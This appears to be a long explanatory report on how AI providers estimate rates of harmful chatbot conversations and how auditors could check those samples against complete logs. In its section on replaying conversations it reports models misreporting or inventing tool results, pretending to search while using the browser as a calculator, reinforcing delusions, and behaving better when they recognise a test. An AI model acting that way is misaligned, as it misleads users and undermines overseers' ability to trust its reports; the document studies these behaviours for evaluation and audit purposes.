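Coding shows little sign of a gap between the public collections and Claude.ai. Tamkin and colleagues put it at 15% to 25% of conversations in all three datasets, though even this comparison is rough because Clio creates new categories for each dataset. The Midjourney prompts and the tests of chatbots' limits are harder to explain by differences in labels or dates, since they fit what we know about where the conversations came from. Separating the causes would require applying one fixed list of categories to conversations from the same months.

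The three outside groups that worked with Anthropic couldn't read Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat first. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

OpenAI also tested its Signals classifiers on WildChat by comparing their labels with human labels. Those results may not hold for ChatGPT's own traffic, especially for kinds of use that are rare in WildChat.

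### Comparisons with the complete log

The checks that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for these studies mostly test the labels. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier's labels with technical records of what happened in each session. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. This is stronger evidence than a test on artificial conversations because the records don't depend on Claude's judgement, but it covers only sessions that were already in the sample.

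OpenAI's weighting of Signals to total message volumes comes closest to checking a sample against the complete record, but it uses those totals only to set the weights. The methods page doesn't compare the sample's topics, languages or account types with those in the complete log, or give the share of messages each exclusion removes. With those shares, outsiders could at least calculate how wrong a harm rate might be, as in the example of unrecorded traffic.

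Users can fill part of this gap by donating their chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title as OpenAI's, collects complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A program in each volunteer's browser removes names and contact details before uploading the history. The histories cover several years and come with the volunteer's age, gender and country, whereas WildChat has only single sessions from anonymous users.

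OpenAI's sample excludes people who opted out of training, but they could donate their chat histories. If enough did, researchers could compare their use with that of other donors. Volunteers would still be unrepresentative, though, and people who opted out to protect their privacy may be the least willing to hand over several years of conversations.

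## Rates of harmful conversations estimated from chat logs

OpenAI and Anthropic have also used samples of their logs to estimate how often users show signs of distress and how often a chatbot makes things worse. These estimates can be wrong because the sample may not represent all use, the software that labels the conversations may make mistakes, or people may use the next model differently. Comparing a sample with the complete log tests only whether the sample is representative, because labelling mistakes affect both and even a complete log contains only past conversations.

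### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two rates for each of three kinds of distress.

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

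Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at around 800 million. Of those, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

The user rates are higher because a single message is enough to count a user for the week, while all of that person's other messages count as ordinary ones. If U is the share of users with such signs, m is the average number of messages per user, and k is the average number of messages with signs among the users who have any, then the share of messages is:

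M = U × k / m

For psychosis or mania, U is seven times M. If the average user sent 25 messages a week, users who showed signs of either would have done so in about 3.6 messages each. The published figures are rounded, so the true ratio of U to M could be from about 4 to 15.

This calculation doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI used two definitions. The user rate counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message rate also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. With the broader definition, the user rate would probably be higher than 0.15%.

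A user rate also depends on the period it covers. Suppose the same people use ChatGPT every week, and 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania each week. Over four weeks, the rate would be 0.07% if the same users showed signs every week, but 0.28% if no user showed them in more than one week.

OpenAI doesn't disclose how many conversations it examined, how it chose them or how often its detection software is wrong. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a margin of error or tell which users the sample left out. OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

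OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging ChatGPT's replies, not whether users showed signs of illness. It also reports that GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of its test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases for the test, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often real replies are unacceptable.

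In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. The article in Information for Practice, posted that April, still relied on the October 2025 rates. With 900 million users, those rates would mean 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning. But ChatGPT's users and models had changed since October, so the rates may no longer have applied.

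### How labelling errors distort a rare rate

A detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag. Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations are harmful, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
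| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations, but these are so common that 53% of its flags are false. The observed rate of harmful conversations is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate.

To correct it, we start with how the flags arise:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

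Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade the output of other models.

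The correction works only if the auditor knows the specificity very precisely. If the auditor in the example believed it was 99.95%, the corrected rate would be 0.16%. At 99.8%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the result is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the assumed rate of false positives. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, replaces negative results with zero. In a safety report, such a zero would look like an absence of harm when the detector was actually too inaccurate to measure it.

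Measuring specificity this precisely requires a lot of hand labeling. By the rare-event formula, the auditor needs about 384 false positives to estimate the false-positive rate to within 10%. If the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, people would have to label about 384,000 harmless conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured specificity on 94 dissimilar pairs of comments. Even if a harm detector flagged none of 94 harmless conversations, its false-positive rate could still be almost 4%, about 40 times the rate of harm in the example.

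It's easier to read a sample of the flagged conversations and work out the precision, which is the share that are really harmful. The true rate is the observed rate times the precision, divided by the sensitivity. In the example, that is 0.19% × 47% / 90%, or about 0.1%. Reading 400 flagged conversations would give the precision to within about 5 percentage points. Sensitivity is still hard to measure, because the 100 missed conversations are scattered among nearly a million others.

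OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. It doesn't disclose whether it corrected its published rates for them. The published rate of messages showing signs of psychosis or mania is 0.01%, so a detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless messages would produce that rate even if no user had any symptoms.

False flags can distort user rates even more. Suppose the average user sends 25 messages a week and the detector judges each message separately, wrongly flagging 0.002% of harmless ones. These false flags would make up a fifth of the 0.01% of messages that OpenAI reported. But if they were scattered at random, they would fall on about 0.05% of users, or roughly 70% of the reported 0.07%.

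Low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that handle transactions, using a judge model that detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, so there was no observed rate to correct. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge is almost uninformative, and that any higher rate must be an undercount.

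The second conclusion fails if false positives outnumber the missed cases. If the detector in the example had a sensitivity of only 20%, it would flag 200 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, for a total of 1,199, which is still more than the true total of 1,000. The correction would also magnify any error in the observed rate about five times, because its denominator would be only 0.199. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to one.

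### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) disclose much more about their methods in *Who's in Charge?*. They studied how often a conversation with Claude could disempower users, that is, give them false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer accounts on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these on a scale from none to severe.

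The most common severe risk was distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about being followed. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to users' value judgements and actions were less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

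These ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had taken an action they regretted or that wasn't really their own in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

The rates varied a lot by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. The study covered only consumers, and if business customers ask for personal advice less often, the rate across all of Anthropic's services would be lower.

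A rate of 0.076% in a sample this large means about 1,140 conversations, so the margin of error due to chance is only 6% of the rate. Labelling errors could matter far more. The 1,140 conversations are 1.03% of those that Opus rated, so if Opus wrongly rated 1% of the conversations it saw as severe, nearly all of the severe cases could be false. The screening step makes this less likely, because without it, a false-positive rate of 0.076% would have been enough to produce the same number of cases.

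To test Opus, Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales with a person's. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This shows that Opus broadly applied the scales as the person did, but 50 conversations are too few to detect a 1% error rate. Even if Opus had not wrongly rated any of them as severe, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 7%.

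Ratings that are off by one level can also distort the estimated rate of severe conversations. The study analysed 7,200 conversations rated as having a moderate or severe risk of distorting reality, of which 1,140 were rated severe and about 6,000 moderate. If Opus rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, about 600 of the 1,140 severe ratings would be wrong. Severe conversations rated as moderate could offset some of these errors in the overall rate.

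In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model wrongly discarded 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Correcting for a loss of that size would raise the rates by about 14%. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their figures as precise.

They also looked for a trend between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain the rise, because rates also rose within those subjects.

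But the people who give feedback may have changed. Suppose that 100 rated conversations include 50 complaints about faulty answers and two cases of disempowerment. If a better model reduces the complaints to ten, only 60 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment rises from 2% to 3.3% without any increase in harm. Comparing each month's rated conversations with the complete log for that month would have shown whether this happened, but it had to be done before Anthropic deleted the older conversations.

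### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will misbehave, but no users have tried it yet. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to forecast this by replaying past conversations, which they called production evaluations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a later version on models in the GPT-5 series. It works as follows:

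1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have a grader model check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and use the rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out many of the same groups as OpenAI's usage studies, along with any conversation with an attached file.

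Real conversations have an advantage over invented tests, because models often recognise a test and may behave better during one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It recognised 99% to 100% of traditional tests.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were about ten times as big. The table shows some forecasts the researchers made for GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

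| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependency | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

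The method correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It did worse on the three categories related to mental health, where assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate in each case. The method predicted that encouragement of emotional dependency would fall slightly, but it rose to about two and a half times its previous rate.

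Chance could explain some of these errors. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so the forecast of 3.1 for delusions represents only about six replies. But chance doesn't explain the gap for emotional dependency, where the forecast implies only 21 cases in 200,000 replies and the actual rate implies about 64.

These rates measure bad replies from the model, while OpenAI's earlier estimates, from October 2025, measure signs of distress in users. A user can show signs of psychosis and receive a good reply, so the two rates can move in opposite directions.

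The usefulness of the forecasts depends on what they are compared with. OpenAI already tested new models on prompts that had caused trouble before. The two methods could be compared in 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the older tests in seven. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, replaying gave a better forecast for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

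Williams and colleagues point out that replaying beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors replaying, because assuming no change is bound to do badly in categories where the rate changed a lot, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They later revised the forecasts using an improved method, before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected mistakes in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with, so they don't treat the advantage over the older tests as confirmed.

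They also separated errors caused by the replay system from errors caused by using older conversations. First they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay system, for example from tools that behaved unrealistically. Then they compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to measure the effect of the change in conversations. The largest errors came mostly from the replay system. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

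This is good evidence that past use can predict future use over a few months, at least for similar models. Williams and colleagues warn that this pattern may not hold if a new model has very different abilities or tools, since people may start using it for other things.

An accurate forecast doesn't show that the sample or the grader is right, because the forecast and the later measurement left out the same users and used the same grader. For some kinds of deception, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, so it could become less accurate if future models show less of it.

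The researchers tested how much a less representative sample would matter by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat has few conversations of that kind, and about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages.

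Replaying conversations is also a poor way to find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit for finding them at about one in 200,000 messages. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one such failure.

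## How to run the check on an AI provider's logs

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison of its complete logs with the samples behind these harm rates. The earlier cases suggest how an auditor could make one, and how heavily the result would depend on having something reliable to compare a sample with.

| Sample | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's filtered stream | The Firehose | Top hashtags often in the wrong order |
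| Twitter's 1% sample | Every tweet with one word over four hours | Few errors, but too short a test to catch accounts that post on a schedule |
| One collector's tweets with bullying words | A log rebuilt by eight collectors | 26% of users missing, and no long retweet chain complete |
| Facebook's data on shared links | Facebook's list of widely viewed content | A mismatch, because about half of US users were missing |
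| TikTok's research API | Links from users' viewing histories | About one in eight videos missing, though still public |
| 20 million ChatGPT conversations | The publishers' list of the records they chose | At least 1.7 million replacements, according to the publishers |
| OpenAI's usage data | Total message volumes | No published comparison of content |

### From tweets to chats

The method for comparing topics in tweets needs almost no change for chats. An auditor can label both the sample and the complete log with a fixed list of topics, compare each topic's share in the two, and use Kendall's correlation to see whether the most common topics rank in the same order. With a fixed list, the auditor doesn't have to match up topics that an algorithm found separately in each set.

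Few chats come with coordinates, so the check uses country and language instead. Both matter for safety as well as for describing users. If a chatbot's safeguards work less well in Bengali than in English, a sample with too few Bengali chats will understate the harm.

Network measures are harder to adapt to chat logs, because a chat usually involves one person and a machine, and there are no retweets. But chats can still be linked in two ways. One user's conversations form a chain over time, which matters if a delusion builds up over several weeks. Different accounts may also send the same prompt, as in the network of automated accounts that Anthropic found with Clio. In a random 1% sample of chats, the chance that both chats in a given pair are included is only one in 10,000, so sampling loses these links much faster than it loses chats.

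The bigger differences concern access. Tweets are public, so researchers who couldn't afford the Firehose could rebuild most of it, or post their own tweets and look for them later. Someone else may also have saved a tweet before the user deleted it. Chats are private, and nobody can recover one after both the user and the company have deleted it.

The company under audit also holds the only complete log. Twitter had little reason to care which hashtag about Syria came first, but an AI provider has a lot to lose from a high rate of harm. An auditor therefore has to test the log as well as the sample.

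### Eight steps

An auditor who wants to measure harm in one month of a chatbot's use needs a new sample of chats to read. The auditor may also want to test an older sample that the provider used to calculate a rate it has already published.

1. Define all use. List every product, account type and country, and decide whether to count messages, conversations or users.
2. Compare the size of the log with independent counts, such as billing records or the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) that the servers processed.
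3. Fix the list of records before anyone selects from it.
4. Have the auditor draw the sample at random.
5. Record every chat that the provider loses, withholds or replaces, with the reason.
6. Compute the same measures on the sample and the complete log.
7. Compare the differences with those from repeated random draws of the same size.
8. Report the results separately for each stratum, meaning each part of the log, such as business accounts or temporary chats.

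An older sample can go straight to step 6 once the auditor has a complete log to compare it with.

The independent counts in step 2 should come from systems that need to be accurate for some other purpose. A provider that bills business customers by the token loses money if it undercounts. For free users, the provider can count the tokens its servers generate. If the servers generated 100 billion tokens in a month and the saved replies contain 97 billion, the provider has to explain the other 3%. Some of it may be hidden reasoning, failed requests or the company's own tests, so the auditor should ask the provider to break the gap down by cause and product.

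Meta already does something like this for its figures on harmful posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2022) describes checks that its enforcement, measurement and reporting systems hold consistent data. The company also computes each figure at least twice, using separate programs, and investigates any difference above 0.1%. That is a strict standard for arithmetic, but even 0.1% of chats can matter if they come from banned accounts, since a share that small contained half of all the harm in the earlier example.

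For step 3, the provider can give the auditor a list with the ID, date, stratum and text fingerprint of every chat. The fingerprint is a number computed from the text by a hash function, and it changes if anyone changes the text. The auditor can then tell whether the provider later altered a chat, without having read it. The auditor can't use fingerprints to confirm that the original list was complete.

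The random numbers for step 4 should not exist until the list is final. Otherwise the provider could prepare the chosen chats in advance. Twitter's selection by the millisecond had the same weakness. The auditor could roll dice or use the results of a public lottery held the day after the list is final.

If the auditor draws a sample every week instead of once at the end of the period, nearly all the chats that users delete will have a chance of being selected before the provider erases them.

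Some losses will still occur. An auditor can accept small ones only if the provider reports them instead of filling the gaps without saying so, as the publishers accuse OpenAI of doing.

How much work step 6 takes depends on the measure. Account type, country and date are usually stored as separate fields, so a provider can count them across the complete log without reading any chats. Measuring harm requires running a classifier on every chat. If that is too expensive, the provider can use a much larger random sample from the complete list in place of the complete log.

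The more measures an auditor compares, the more false alarms to expect in step 7. With 100 random draws, a fair sample has about a 2% chance (2 in 101) of scoring higher or lower than all of them on any one measure, so an auditor who compares 50 measures should expect about one false alarm. With 1,000 draws per measure, the expected number drops to 0.1. The auditor should also choose the measures in advance, so that neither side can pick the ones that suit it afterwards.

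### A provider with 100 million chats

Take an invented provider with 100 million chats in a month.

| Stratum | Chats | Harm rate | Harmful chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | 70 million | 0.02% | 14,000 |
| Temporary | 10 million | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| Business | 20 million | 0.01% | 2,000 |
| All | 100 million | 0.026% | 26,000 |

The provider randomly selects one million saved chats, finds 200 harmful ones and publishes a rate of 0.020%. But the saved chats leave out 30% of use. The provider would calculate a margin of error of about 14% of the rate, which gives a range of 0.017% to 0.023% that does not include the true rate.

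The auditor now draws a million chats at random from all 100 million, and repeats this many times. The draws contain 260 harmful chats on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The provider's sample contains 200, about 3.7 standard deviations below that average, so chance is a very poor explanation.

We can use Meng's identity again to see how much information the sample holds. The error is 0.006 percentage points, or 0.00006, and the variance of a yes-or-no measure with a rate of 0.00026 is almost exactly 0.00026. Dividing the variance by the squared error gives about 72,000. The provider's million chats are therefore about as accurate as 72,000 chats drawn at random from the complete log.

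The check could have missed this. Most samples of a million saved chats would, by chance, contain between 172 and 228 harmful ones, and 228 is only two standard deviations below the average random draw. With Morstatter and colleagues' threshold of three standard deviations, a sample of this size would fail about four times in five. A sample of 100,000 saved chats would typically be only 1.2 standard deviations too low and would usually pass.

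Counting the chats of each type is a far more sensitive test. A random sample of a million chats would contain 100,000 temporary chats, give or take 600, and the provider's sample contains none. The auditor can see this without labelling any chats. But the count doesn't show whether temporary chats are more harmful than saved ones, so the auditor still has to sample them.

Adding whatever chats are easiest to get can make the provider's estimate worse. If the provider added business chats in the right proportion, the sample would represent 90% of use instead of 70%, but the estimated rate would fall from 0.020% to 0.018%, even further from the truth. The original sample left out both the safest chats and the most harmful ones, and those two errors partly cancelled out. This is a good reason to report each stratum separately, so that readers can see which parts of the log the total includes.

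### Weighting a deliberately uneven sample

A simple random draw of a million chats would include only about 100 harmful temporary chats, which gives a margin of error of 20% for the temporary stratum. Temporary chats are the riskiest tenth of the log, so the auditor may want a more precise figure for them. The auditor could draw more temporary chats than their share of the log and correct for it afterwards.

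The correction again weights each chat by one divided by its inclusion probability. If yᵢ is 1 for a harmful chat and 0 for any other, and πᵢ is the chat's chance of entering the sample, then:

estimated number of harmful chats = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Statisticians call this sum over the sampled chats the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It gives the right answer on average, because a chat with a one in 25 chance of selection adds 25 to the total in one of every 25 possible samples and nothing in the rest.

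| Stratum | Chats drawn | Chance of selection | Harmful chats found | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | 400,000 | 1 in 175 | 80 | 175 | 14,000 |
| Temporary | 400,000 | 1 in 25 | 400 | 25 | 10,000 |
| Business | 200,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

Without weights, the auditor would report 500 harmful chats in a million, or 0.050%, nearly twice the true rate. Weighting gives a total of 26,000 and a rate of 0.026%. The margin for temporary chats falls from 20% to 10%, but the overall margin grows from 12% to 13% because the sample now has fewer saved chats.

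An auditor can save a lot of reading by using a classifier to help choose which chats to read. Suppose the classifier flags 40,000 of the 100 million chats, including 20,000 of the 26,000 harmful ones. The auditor reads every flagged chat, with a weight of one, and a random one in 1,000 of the rest, with a weight of 1,000. The random sample should contain about six harmful chats, which count as 6,000. The auditor reads about 140,000 chats in total and gets a margin of error of about 18%, compared with about 33% for a simple random sample of the same size.

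Large weights are risky, though. If the auditor had drawn only 2,000 business chats, each would have a weight of 10,000. Most samples would contain no harmful business chats, but about one in six would contain exactly one, which would add 10,000 to an estimate that should be 2,000.

Suppose the provider doesn't save temporary chats, so their chance of selection is zero. The auditor can still weight the saved and business chats to stand for all 100 million, but the estimate would be about 17,800 harmful chats instead of 26,000, because the auditor can't learn from those two groups that temporary chats are five times as likely to be harmful as saved ones. The auditor should report a rate for the 90 million chats on the list and give the number of missing chats separately.

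### Sampling whole users

A random sample of conversations is the right tool for a rate per conversation, but it breaks up people's histories. If a sample contains 1% of conversations, the number of chats it includes from a user who had 20 follows the binomial distribution:

probability of two or more = 1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

The user has an 18% chance of appearing in the sample, and if they do, it will nearly always include only one of their chats. An auditor who reads that chat might see the user ask whether their neighbours are watching them, without learning that the chatbot had been agreeing with the user for a month.

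If the auditor instead draws 1% of users and takes all their chats, each user has a 1% chance of appearing with a complete history. Suppose a million users have 20 chats each, which makes 19 million pairs of consecutive chats. A 1% sample of chats keeps both chats in about 1,900 of those pairs, while a 1% sample of users keeps about 190,000 pairs. Both samples contain around 200,000 chats.

Sampling by user gives a less precise estimate of the rate per conversation, because one person's chats tend to resemble each other. The formula for exchanges within a conversation also applies here. If chats by the same user have a correlation of 0.1, a million chats from 50,000 users with 20 each give about the same precision as 345,000 chats drawn separately. The auditor should therefore sample both by user and by conversation, and use each sample for the questions it suits.

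Sampling users is also worse for privacy, since a complete history reveals much more about someone than a single chat. Some people have several accounts or use a chatbot without logging in, so the auditor is sampling accounts rather than people.

Neither design is good at finding the same prompt in many accounts. If 100 accounts each send a prompt once, a 1% sample of users will contain one of those accounts on average, and has only a 26% chance of containing two or more. To find such groups, the auditor can select prompts by a hash of their text, which takes either every copy of a prompt or none. That was an argument against hashing the text for Twitter's 1% sample, but here it keeps the group together. Senders can defeat this method by changing a word each time, and then the auditor would have to search the complete log for similar prompts.

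### Privacy, cost and trust in the log

Users didn't agree to let an auditor read their chats, and the dispute over ChatGPT's logs in New York showed how hard it is to remove personal details from them. But most of the check needs only totals. The auditor can write a program that counts harmful chats by stratum, and the provider can run it inside its own systems and release the counts. The provider can make the repeated random draws there too.

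Totals can still reveal that a particular user had a harmful chat, for example if a count is 12 with that user included and 11 without. The provider can prevent this by adding a little random noise to each count. In the invented example, noise with a standard deviation of 10 would raise the uncertainty in a count of 260 from about 16 to 19, which hardly matters. But it would make the count useless in a stratum with only three harmful chats.

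An auditor who sees only totals can't tell whether the classifier labelled the chats correctly, so somebody has to read a few hundred of them. The auditor could do this on the provider's premises, with names and contact details masked, and take away only the number of errors.

In New York, OpenAI's main technical objection to a larger sample was cost. An auditor can avoid much of this cost by agreeing with the provider in advance on what to measure, so that the provider computes the results while recent chats are still searchable. Running a classifier on every chat may also be cheaper than it sounds. If an average chat has 2,000 tokens and a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens, labelling 100 million chats would cost $20,000, and labelling ten billion would cost $2 million.

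The provider could hand over a false or incomplete log, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Auditors can test for it by holding test conversations and looking for them in the log, much as Pfeffer and colleagues planted tweets. If all 3,000 test conversations appear in the log, the loss rate for chats of that kind is probably no higher than about 0.12%. If auditors spread the tests evenly over ten strata, the limit for each stratum rises to about 1.2%.

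The test conversations must include the kinds that a provider might be tempted to omit. Some should contain requests the chatbot should refuse, sent from accounts that the provider may then ban. Others should be temporary chats, or chats that the auditors later delete. The auditors should use ordinary devices and payment cards so that the provider can't recognise the test conversations. These conversations can also show whether the provider ran the auditors' counting program properly. If 500 of them contain the same made-up word, the program should report 500 chats with that word before any noise is added.

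Business customers can help check the part of the log that auditors find hardest to reach. A company that keeps its own record of requests to a model could compare its total with the provider's. If the totals disagree for many customers, the log is incomplete, regardless of the results of the test conversations.

These tests make it harder to hide a large group of chats, but a provider could still remove a small number of very harmful ones. If it removed 50 of the 26,000 in the example, the tests described here probably wouldn't detect it.

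### What Meta's auditors examined

Social media companies have let outsiders check their figures on harmful content before. In 2018, Facebook set up a group of experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance to assess its figures, according to Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). In August 2020, the company promised a full outside assessment. *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020), which the company later updated, reports that Facebook chose the accounting firm EY in May 2021, explained its systems and supplied the data and evidence EY asked for. EY signed its opinion a year later.

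Meta estimates prevalence as the share of views that show rule-breaking content. It samples views, has at least two people judge each one, and calls in a third if they disagree. In the last three months of 2021, bullying and harassment accounted for 0.11% to 0.12% of views on Facebook, and hate speech for 0.02% to 0.03%. Meta gave only an upper limit of 0.05% for terrorist propaganda, which was too rare to estimate well.

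EY concluded that Meta had fairly stated its figures and designed suitable controls. This was a step towards accountability, as Sarang says in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, but EY's opinion was narrow. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), which includes the opinion, EY gives no assurance about how Meta identified or labelled harmful content, and no opinion on the appendix where Meta describes its sampling.

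That appendix states that the prevalence figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram with more than 90% of views, but not every language. Suppose the missing part had 10% of views and five times the rate of bullying. Under the formula for replaced records, the true rate would be 1.4 times the estimate, or about 0.16%. Meta could have calculated its published figure correctly and still been wrong about the whole service. An AI provider could likewise get a clean audit opinion on a harm rate calculated from saved chats alone, unless the auditor's instructions include checking the sampling frame.

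The European Union's Digital Services Act has since required very large platforms to undergo yearly audits. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examined the first reports. For 10 of the 15 services listed, the researchers could not tell from the company's own risk assessment how it had sampled content. Snapchat did best, with daily random samples and a stated margin of error.

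The auditors' reports also varied. EY said its rule was to sample 25 items from any population of more than 250, and at least 40 if it found an exception. This makes sense for testing whether a company follows a procedure, such as replying to complaints on time, although a sample of 25 with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. The sample is far too small to find rare harm reliably. In the invented example, 25 random chats would have about a one in 150 chance of including a harmful one.

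Sekwenz and colleagues also distinguish between samples taken before and after a platform removes harmful content. The first show what people upload, and the second show what other users can see. An auditor of chat logs should likewise decide whether to count harmful requests that the chatbot refused and harmful answers that a filter blocked before the user saw them.

### Access under the White House accord, Illinois law and EU law

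The newest promise of outside audits is also the vaguest. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment with the White House in September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by the end of January.

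The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. None of the deadlines Stan lists concerns access to usage logs, so each auditor will have to negotiate for it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair.

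Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year and may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

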